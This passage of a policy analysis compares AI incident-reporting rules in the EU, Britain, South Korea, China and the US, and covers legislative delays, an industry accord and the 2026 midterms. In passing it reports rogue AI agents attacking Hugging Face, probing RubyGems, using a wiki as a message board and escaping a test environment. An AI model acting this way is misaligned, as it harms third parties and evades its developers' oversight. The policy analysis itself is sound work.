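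Both duties depend on the same definition, quoted in DLA Piper (2025). An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death is enough, which is far below the catastrophe threshold in California's SB 53. The European definition can also cover a discriminatory hiring program, which no American frontier law does. But it covers only harm that has happened, and it doesn't say how much property damage is "serious". DLA Piper reports that companies have widely criticized this vagueness.

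In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice, written by independent experts, that fills some of the gaps. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the act. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both still have to obey the act.

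The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a cyberattack. It also covers near misses, which the act never mentions. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that a near miss can oblige a company to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model. A company therefore has to keep track of near misses but doesn't have to report each one. Under the Code, a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which gives companies less reason to stay silent in doubtful cases, though the Commission can still fine a company that broke the rules.

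### What OpenAI told Brussels

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their models' attacks on other organizations before the public knew, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack a day after tracing it to its agents, so European officials heard within a day of that discovery, sooner than any of the American texts would have required. The Commission couldn't fine either company until August 2, 2026, so the threat of an immediate penalty can't explain the speed.

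Lawyers disagree about whether the act required a report. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that it did in this case but may not in future ones. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews reporting, notes that other legal experts doubt the act applies. One likely reason is that the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before release, and an unreleased research model drove most of the attack.

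Two less serious episodes show how much depends on the company's own judgement. Between May 11 and July 2, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, as a message board. Four security researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*. Hennis doubts that this meets the act's threshold, since nobody died, no infrastructure failed, and posting messages on a dormant wiki falls far short of serious property damage.

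It isn't clear whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. On September 7 a Commission spokesman confirmed that an incident report from OpenAI had arrived but wouldn't say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* assumed he meant a report about the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* wrote that OpenAI had not reported it. In the remarks Swissinfo quotes, the spokesman didn't say which incident the report was about, so he may have meant the one on Hugging Face.

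The second episode involved RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' other claims. The Commission told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report. Euractiv infers that the company interprets its duty to report serious incidents fairly narrowly. If OpenAI's account is right, though, there was no serious incident to report.

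### The Commission's first questions

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from model providers, evaluate a model itself and impose fines. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million, while SB 53 caps each penalty at $1 million.

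The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, dates them to August 24. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29 and describes two sets. One went to some of the most advanced developers and covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

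The Commission then pressed OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. According to Bot Mutiny, the companies had volunteered documents that the AI Office found insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked whether new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power to follow up on a report that lacks detail.

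The answers may still be hard to check. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups complained that the act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

The AI Office runs an anonymous channel for people with professional ties to a model provider, including engineers and contractors. Officials can ask follow-up questions without learning who the person is. Unlike SB 53's special protection, the channel isn't limited to safety staff.

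### What Europe postponed

In November 2025, Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* reported that the Commission wanted to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. The resulting Digital Omnibus on AI became law in July 2026, less than eight months later, while the AI Act itself had taken more than three years. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or education, now begin on December 2, 2027, instead of in August 2026. Those for AI inside regulated products begin on August 2, 2028.

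It is unclear whether the incident-reporting duty for high-risk systems moved with them. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* postpones only the first three sections of the act's Chapter III. Article 73, which sets out the reporting duty, is outside those sections, so on paper the duty began on August 2, 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that duties the Omnibus doesn't address keep their dates. But the postponed sections contain the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk, and until those rules apply, it is hard to see which provider would have to file a report. When the delay was agreed, the law firm Pinsent Masons listed incident reporting as part of the high-risk regime, and treating it that way is probably closer to what will happen in practice.

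Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Omnibus takes AI in machines out of the full high-risk regime. The Commission must write equivalent requirements, including the Article 73 duty, into the EU's machinery rules.

The official reason for the delay is that Europe wasn't ready. The recitals in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cite late technical standards, which tell companies how to comply, and the slow creation of national supervisors. Forkast's reporting supports this explanation, with only nine of the 27 member countries having fully designated their authorities by June 2026. Incident reports are of little use in countries where no authority is responsible for reading them.

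In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and Mistral, also called for a two-year pause in the act. Member governments complained about the pace too, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. According to a policy brief from that autumn, *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), Brussels's attention was beginning to shift "from regulation toward competitiveness". The Commission accepted part of that argument. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* lists lower compliance costs and a more "innovation-friendly environment" among its aims.

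Some lobbying focused on incident reporting. After the Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025, BSA (2025), a trade group for software companies, asked it to limit reporting to "genuinely serious harms" and to align the requirements with existing laws. The request has some merit, since a company that suffers a cyberattack may already have to notify several European authorities. But a narrow definition would exclude many of the early warnings that reporting is meant to catch.

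The frontier duty survived, even though the 40 companies had wanted to pause that part of the act too. Two factors probably mattered, neither related to American federalism. The Code of Practice was available, while the standards for high-risk systems were not. The politics also differed, because the frontier rules apply to a small number of mostly foreign developers, whereas the high-risk rules reach banks, employers and manufacturers in every member country.

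The Omnibus postponed duties, but it also strengthened the AI Office's ability to enforce them. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the office now has sole supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and will receive serious incident reports directly.

### Britain's promised bill

In July 2024, Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in Britain's House of Commons. In the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for the parliamentary session, Labour promised legislation on the companies developing the most powerful AI models. In November, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he expected to legislate the following year.

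The first plan was a short bill that would have required companies to submit their models to Britain's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. The institute already tested models with the companies' consent.

In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had put the bill off until at least the summer. They wanted to stay in step with the Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June the newspaper reported a further delay of at least a year because Kyle wanted a broader bill that also dealt with copyright. By autumn 2026 the government had still not introduced a frontier AI bill.

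The second reason is that, as with the Great American AI Act, a narrow measure that might have passed was held back for a broad one, which brought musicians, publishers and film-makers into the argument. Unlike the sponsors of the American draft, British ministers could have passed the narrow bill first.

Britain's Labour government could have used its Commons majority to pass an AI disclosure rule quickly, but it used it to defeat one. The House of Lords voted several times in 2025 to make AI companies reveal which copyrighted works they had used in training. The Commons rejected the requirement each time, and the bill passed with a promise of reports on the subject instead.

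Incident reporting has had even less attention than testing. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned in 2024 that AI lacked the kind of incident tracking used in aviation and medicine, according to *AI incident reporting shortcomings leave regulatory safety hole*. The AI Security Institute can find dangerous capabilities before a model is released, but it has no legal right to be told about incidents afterwards.

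### South Korea, China and their neighbors

South Korea's legislature passed the AI Basic Act by an overwhelming majority in December 2024, weeks after the president's brief declaration of martial law set off a political crisis. The act took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to label AI-generated content and to tell users when a product relies on generative AI or high-impact AI, the latter meaning AI that can seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must also assess and reduce risks, set up a system to monitor safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The act sets no deadline for reporting individual incidents.

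The maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), a fiftieth of the maximum under SB 53. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Startups had complained that they weren't ready, and the government wants the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers. The law influences large developers mostly through the ministry's attention and their wish to avoid embarrassment.

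China moved earlier, and in July 2025 it and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. Chinese rules from 2023 require providers that find illegal content on their services to stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Since September 2025, providers have had to put visible labels on much AI-generated content and embed hidden data in the files to identify the source.

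The Chinese system gives officials a great deal of information but outsiders very little. The regulator publishes lists of registered services, but not the companies' test results. Much of the testing checks whether a model produces politically forbidden text, which does not show whether it could escape its developer's control. A separate rule gives most network operators only four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident, so Chinese officials might learn quickly of an attack by a rogue agent. But that rule was written for networks in general, and it may not cover an agent that deceives its developer without causing a breach.

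Even China, a one-party state, has hesitated over broad AI regulation. Its cabinet included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025, while continuing to issue narrower rules.

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended and all unfinished bills lapsed. It would have made those responsible for high-impact systems notify a minister of actual or likely material harm. The government held only a minority of seats, had combined the bill with a large privacy reform, and was still arguing over the package in committee when the session ended. Japan passed a law in 2025 that lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and advise companies, but imposes no fines on those that don't cooperate. The government may therefore learn a good deal only from companies that value its goodwill.

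### The fear of acting alone

British ministers, European executives and Korean startups all argued, in some form, that AI companies can choose where to invest and that a disclosure law makes the country that passes it a little more costly or risky than others. That country loses investment, while other countries can read whatever the law makes public, so each government waits for the others to act.

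Suppose a reporting law is worth 2 units, after costs, to the country that passes it, and another 2 to a second country that learns from the reports. If only one country passes the law, some investment moves to the other.

| Investment that moves | What the country does | Its result if the other country acts | Its result if the other country waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Acts | 4 | −1 |
| 3 | Waits | 5 | 0 |
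| 1 | Acts | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | Waits | 3 | 0 |

If a disclosure law would drive away 3 units of investment, each country does better by waiting, whatever the other does. Both then end up with 0, although each would have had 4 if they had acted together. If the law would drive away only 1 unit, each country does better by acting, and neither needs an agreement. The turning point is 2 units, so the argument depends on how much investment a disclosure law drives away.

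For frontier developers the amount is probably small, because these laws depend on where the customers are. As Cooley notes, the AI Act applies to any provider that puts AI on the EU market, wherever it is based. A company that moved its office from Paris to London would still be subject to Article 55 unless it stopped selling in the EU.

Evidence from places that acted early supports this view, though not conclusively. The largest American developers signed Europe's Code, and there is no known case of a frontier developer leaving California because of SB 53. New York and Illinois followed California with somewhat stricter laws, the opposite of what the argument predicts. In October 2025, ten months after South Korea passed its act, Amazon's cloud business promised to invest at least another $5 billion there. But the South Korean act is a weak test because its fines are tiny, and California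 had advantages in talent and capital that few places can match.

In 2024 Meta withheld from Europe an AI model that handles images as well as text, and Apple delayed several AI features there. Meta blamed uncertainty over data protection and Apple blamed a competition law, so these cases show that European regulation in general can limit consumers' access to AI products, but they don't show that incident reporting does. Europe also attracts much less AI investment than the United States, but that gap predates the AI Act.

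The argument is stronger for the high-risk rules. A German manufacturer can't escape these by moving its headquarters either, but the cost of documenting and testing every system may make it adopt AI more slowly than an American rival. Disclosure is only part of that cost, but when Europe postponed the expensive requirements, it also delayed the practical effect of the reporting duty.

Governments also fear retaliation from Washington. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Unlike an investor's decision to move, this threat depends on the White House, and it helps explain why Britain wanted to keep its approach in line with America's. American opposition to AI rules can therefore delay laws even in countries without America's constitutional disputes.

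### Common forms for reporting

A shared reporting system should help countries that fear acting alone. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published a common framework for AI incident reports in early 2025. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the framework can serve both mandatory and voluntary systems. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 (2025) is meant to align European reporting with it. Companies have less reason to complain about cost if they can send nearly the same form to several governments.

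The OECD cannot require anyone to fill in the form. Its public monitor of AI incidents relies on news reports, as the AI Incident Database does. The OECD also runs a voluntary questionnaire for the G7, a group of seven large democracies, in which developers themselves describe how they manage risks.

Agreement on a form also requires agreement on what counts as an incident. In December 2025, 36 experts from 12 countries discussed this in London, and The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarizes the session. Some definitions cover only proven harm, while others include near misses and hazards. The report recommends mandatory reporting of severe incidents and voluntary reporting of near misses. It warns that reporting rules without enforcement "document incidents faster without preventing them". It also mentions that India has announced a national incident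 database. Uuk reports that the EU is now seeking wider rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, but none of these bodies can force a developer to disclose anything.

The table sets the main obstacles side by side.

| Obstacle | United States | European Union | Britain | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute over which level of government makes the rules | Central to the federal deadlock | Largely settled by one EU-wide act | Not a factor | Not a factor | Not a factor |
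| Government can't get a bill through the legislature | Yes | No | No, it has a large majority | No, the act passed easily | No |
| Fear of losing investment or falling behind | Used against state and federal bills | Helped to delay the high-risk rules | Part of the reported reason for the first delay | Probably contributed to small fines and a grace period | Possible reason for dropping a general AI law |
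| Missing standards or supervisors | Little known about state offices' resources | Main official reason for the delay | Testing institute exists but has no legal right to reports | Startups said they weren't ready | No sign of it |
| Incident rules unclear or narrow | State laws miss most events without injuries | "Serious" is vague; near misses need no report | No duty exists | No deadline for individual incidents | Focus on illegal content and cybersecurity |
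| Findings stay with officials | Incident reports confidential | Incident reports go to the AI Office or national authorities | Institute publishes some test results | Risk results go to a ministry | Almost all filings |

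## How incidents, elections and voluntary pledges change the odds

A bill that stalls one year can pass the next, after an accident or an election. The political scientist John Kingdon explained why in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. In his account, officials come to see some condition as a problem while specialists separately develop proposals that may wait years for officials' attention. A "policy window" opens when a crisis or a change of government lets advocates present one of those proposals as a solution to a problem that people in power want to solve. The window usually closes soon, because news coverage shifts to other topics, officials leave, nobody has a proposal ready, or people feel they have already dealt with the problem.

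In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied crises he called focusing events, which are sudden, rare and harmful, and which the public and policymakers learn about at about the same time. In one of his cases, which bears directly on AI, Congress had argued about oil spills for some 15 years, largely over whether federal law should override stricter state laws. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil in Alaska. Within 17 months Congress had passed the Oil Pollution Act, which let the states keep their stricter rules. The spill could have this effect because legislators already had bills and sponsors, and needed only a reason to settle their dispute.

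### The Colonial Pipeline attack and the law that followed

The closest precedent for AI incident reporting began on May 7, 2021, when criminals locked computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and gas stations across the Southeast ran out of fuel. Four days after the attack, the acting head of the federal cybersecurity agency told senators that Colonial had not contacted his agency, which had learned of the attack from the FBI.

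In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a panel Congress had created, had already recommended a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks. The SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies got into federal agencies' networks, increased support for the idea that December.

The Transportation Security Administration acted first because it already had authority over pipelines. Three weeks after the pipeline attack, it ordered operators to report cyber incidents within 12 hours. In July 2021, senators from both parties introduced a bill with a 24-hour deadline, which industry groups considered too short, and later versions allowed 72 hours. The House added a reporting duty to the annual defense bill, but negotiators dropped it in December. After Russia invaded Ukraine, fear of Russian cyberattacks helped the sponsors get the measure into a large spending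 bill, which President Biden signed on March 15, 2022, ten months after the attack.

Even then, no company had to file a report. Congress had left the cybersecurity agency to define which companies and incidents the law covered, and the duty to report begins only when the agency issues a final rule. The agency published a proposal in April 2024 that would cover more than 300,000 organizations. It missed the law's autumn 2025 deadline for the final rule and set a new target of May 2026. In June 2026, more than five years after the attack, the Institute for Security and Technology was still waiting for a settled definition.

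The FRONTIER Act, the main federal disclosure bill, would leave less to officials because it defines an incident and sets the 72-hour deadline itself. But developers would file through a channel that a new Under Secretary of Commerce would have to set up within 180 days (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). If the President signed the bill on January 3, 2027, the channel would be due on July 2. The Canary Institute's *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026) points out that the bill provides no money for the Under Secretary, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint without a Senate vote. An administration that didn't want the reports could therefore be slow to collect them.

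### What followed the AI incidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a weaker focusing event than the pipeline shutdown. It hurt nobody and caused no queues, and its most alarming details appeared in technical reports. But Congress was better prepared, because two legislators from different parties had published a draft law six weeks earlier. The table shows the main responses and how far the summer's incidents explain them.

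| Date in 2026 | Response | Link to the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| June 25 | Bill to require incident reports within seven days | None, since it came first |
| July 23 | FRONTIER Act introduced | Mostly drafted before; the attack added urgency |
| July 23 | AI Kill Switch Act introduced | Partly a response, but might not cover the attack |
| September | Senator Hawley plans an investigation of OpenAI | Direct response |
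| September | Senate talks on a bipartisan safety bill | Mainly prompted by a researcher's resignation |
| September 30 | Federal Trade Commission confirms an inquiry into AI developers | Reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed its role |
| December | No federal statute | |

The FRONTIER Act grew out of months of negotiation. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI 2026) writes that Representative Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption of state AI laws. Lori Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced its Mythos model's hacking capabilities. The company's disclosure helped win her support, as a disaster might have, before anyone had suffered a loss.

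It is harder to say why the reporting deadline changed. The June draft allowed 15 days, as California does, although New York and Illinois had settled on 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The July bill shortened the deadline to 72 hours. In the announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026), the bill's sponsors named different influences. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited that week's escape from a developer's test environment, while Scott Peters, a California Democrat, credited advice from researchers and civil society groups.

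The bill's text is stamped the morning of July 22, a day after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. Changing one number takes little time, so the attack could have prompted the shorter deadline. But the sponsors also wanted to displace the New York and Illinois laws, and would have struggled to defend a deadline five times as long as the one in those laws. That was reason enough to shorten it even without the attack.

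Other parts of the bill that look like responses to the attack are older. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the June draft already covered safety incidents that harmed nobody. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office, whose file name is dated July 21, describes the power to suspend a dangerous model, so the sponsors had probably settled on that power before OpenAI's announcement.

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had proposed the seven-day reporting rule in June, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. Developers would have had to tell the Commerce Department if a model tried to evade human oversight or resist shutdown. In the most serious cases, the department would then have had 48 hours to notify congressional leaders, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial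 intelligence*.

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Moran and the California Democrat Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a dangerous system to be shut down. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would count an incident only if it happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and involved a system that the company offers to others. The July attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill apparently would not cover it. This suggests that Lieu and Moran either drafted most of the bill earlier or wrote it in a hurry.

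Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry is the clearest case of the attack prompting official action. LaCasse reports that Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and asked for answers by October 1. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry is less clearly linked to the attack. An official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on September 30, but Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI said anything about Hugging Face.

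The incidents probably affected the companies' public position more than the text of the bills. On September 9 OpenAI wrote to congressional offices to urge them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation". Opponents found it harder to argue that a reporting law would cripple the industry when one of its largest companies was asking for federal rules.

A ready bill and a willing sponsor were not always enough. Obernolte sponsored the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the House, and Lieu cosponsored it. The bill had been before a House committee for over a year when an Anthropic researcher resigned in September with a public warning. By late November the committee had not met to amend and vote on it. Kingdon's theory explains such failures more easily than it predicts them, because analysts usually identify a policy window after a law has passed.

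It is also too early to say that this window has closed. Congress took 312 days to act after the pipeline attack, and by December 1, 133 days had passed since OpenAI's disclosure. At the same pace, an AI law would pass in late May 2027. But the pipeline law had advantages that the FRONTIER Act lacks. Its sponsors included the leaders of the relevant committees, and they faced no comparable fight over state law. They could also attach it to a spending bill, and a second crisis revived it after it stalled.

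### How a pledge can take the place of a law

An industry pledge can end the period in which a law could pass by persuading legislators that the problem has been dealt with. If a company expects a law to cost it $10 million and gives the law a 40% chance of passing, the expected cost is $4 million. A pledge that costs $2 million and cuts the chance to 10% lowers the total to $3 million, so the company gains by making it. If the chance was only 10% to begin with, the expected cost is $1 million, which is less than the cost of the pledge, so the pledge isn't worth making. This suggests that companies will promise most when a law looks likely and lose interest as the threat fades.

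In 2000, the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett found a similar pattern in American pollution data. Toxic emissions fell faster in states where environmental groups had more members, and where the threat of stricter laws was presumably more credible.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came at such a moment, on September 29, 2026, after a summer of incidents and with Congress under pressure to act. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised four layers of oversight, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes:

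- The company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord created no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the government doesn't appoint the auditors and that the companies don't have to use the same tests. If a signatory stopped its audits, no official could order it to resume them. At most, the Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice.

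A more basic limit is that none of the Accord's four layers obliges a company to publish anything or tell the government about an incident. Under the Accord, the auditor's findings go to the company's board. From 2028, Illinois will require companies to publish a summary of each audit. The Accord may make companies safer by helping directors learn of problems that managers would have missed, but it does little to reduce anyone else's uncertainty.

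An earlier voluntary scheme was even more secretive. In June the White House set up a process for developers to share some frontier models with the government before release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House discussed the rules with leading companies at a meeting on August 4 but didn't publish them. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain them under the Freedom of Information Act. Officials may learn a lot from the models, but without the rules, outsiders can't tell whether companies are following them.

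A company can also withdraw a pledge. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, included a promise to pause development if the company couldn't provide adequate safeguards. A new version in February 2026 dropped that promise. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on risk reports and safety roadmaps, so it gives outsiders more information but less assurance that the company will pause development.

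Competition is the most likely reason for Anthropic's retreat. A company that pauses alone loses ground to rivals that continue, and the public may be no safer. In 2025, OpenAI similarly reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. The timing of Anthropic's retreat fits the calculation above, since Congress had no serious disclosure bill in February. But the company had been supporting state safety laws, so it probably hadn't made the promise mainly to avoid regulation.

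A disclosure law wouldn't necessarily have prevented the change. California's law requires a company to follow its published framework but lets the company rewrite that framework. Only minimum standards, which the FRONTIER Act would introduce, would limit how much a company could remove.

### How a pledge can prepare a law

The opposing view is that voluntary practice gives legislators something to build on, and California's SB 53 is the best example. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which several leading developers had already done. SB 53 made publication a legal duty the following year. According to the act's findings, major developers already published frameworks, but not all of them did so consistently enough.

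The existing frameworks made the bill easier to write and to defend. Legislators could see what a framework contained, and no developer could plausibly claim that producing one was impossible. But the law kept the main weakness of the voluntary system, which is that each company chooses its own danger thresholds.

The Accord's voluntary commitments could also become law. Its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and companies that have paid for outside audits for a year or two will find it hard to call them unworkable. But legislators could copy the frameworks that preceded SB 53 because they were public, and the Accord lets companies keep their auditors' reports private. Unless some companies publish these reports, Congress will have little evidence about which kinds of audit find problems.

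At an event on August 24, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said that voluntary reports from AI companies "have proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting with the power to investigate. The FRONTIER Act was already waiting for a hearing when the companies signed the Accord, so the Accord cannot explain why Congress passed nothing in the summer. Any effect will show in 2027, when opponents of a new law can cite the Accord as a reason to wait.

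### What the midterms changed

According to Lau and colleagues, the November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of the Senate and a House majority of at least 259 to 173. President Trump keeps his veto until January 2029.

Investigations are likely to come first because they don't need the president's signature. Senator Ed Markey wrote that Congress would have to "plant new forests" to print all its subpoenas. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and allied groups want to examine AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, among other subjects. A committee with subpoena power can demand logs and internal messages that California's reporting office cannot. An inquiry can therefore partly replace a reporting law, but a committee investigates incidents it already knows about, while a reporting law is mainly meant to reveal incidents that would otherwise stay unknown.

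The president could veto legislation. If every member votes and all the Democrats support an override, it would still need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Joining a caucus is much easier than voting against a president, and the new House AI safety caucus began with eight Republican members.

It is uncertain whether the president would use the veto. His administration rejected Utah's disclosure bill outright, and a federal law that let states go further would conflict with his campaign against state AI laws. But he has also asked Congress for a national standard and signed an accord that mentions turning its steps into law. He would find it awkward to veto a bill that made the accord's audits compulsory, particularly if the companies that signed with him supported it. Crowell & Moring conclude only that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

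Sponsors could also attach a reporting duty to a bill that the President needs, as they did in 2022. In November, after a controversy over Nvidia's sales to China, members of both parties were trying to do this with limits on chip exports, and the Republican Speaker and the Democratic leader both supported putting them in the annual defense bill. The FRONTIER Act had no such backing.

The parties have opposite incentives before the new Congress opens on January 3. Republicans still control the House, and the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) reports that they hoped to pass the summer's AI bill while they did. Lieu also wants a vote on his shutdown bill before then. But Democrats who want to protect state laws would be worse off with a federal ceiling on those laws now than with no federal law, and they can expect a better offer in January. Their party's victory put supporters of disclosure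 in charge, but it also made an immediate compromise less attractive to them.

It also put the cooperation behind the FRONTIER Act at risk. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill in July, and the Republicans accepted new duties on developers in return for preemption of state laws. Trahan's revision would preempt only weaker state laws, and Obernolte had not accepted it by December 1. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would also keep stricter state laws in force.

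A bill with only Democratic sponsors could pass the new House. In the Senate, it would still need four Republicans to end a filibuster, and they would be voting for a bill their party had not helped write. Democrats might also be divided. Peters supported the original bill partly because it would replace a patchwork of state laws, but the revision would leave those laws in place. If Trahan kept the ceiling on state laws to keep Obernolte's support, she would lose Democrats who defend those laws.

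The states may act before Congress resolves this. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. More state laws would make a single federal rule more valuable to the companies, which might then accept stricter federal duties to get one. But the new majority would also give up more by agreeing to a federal limit on how strict state laws can be.
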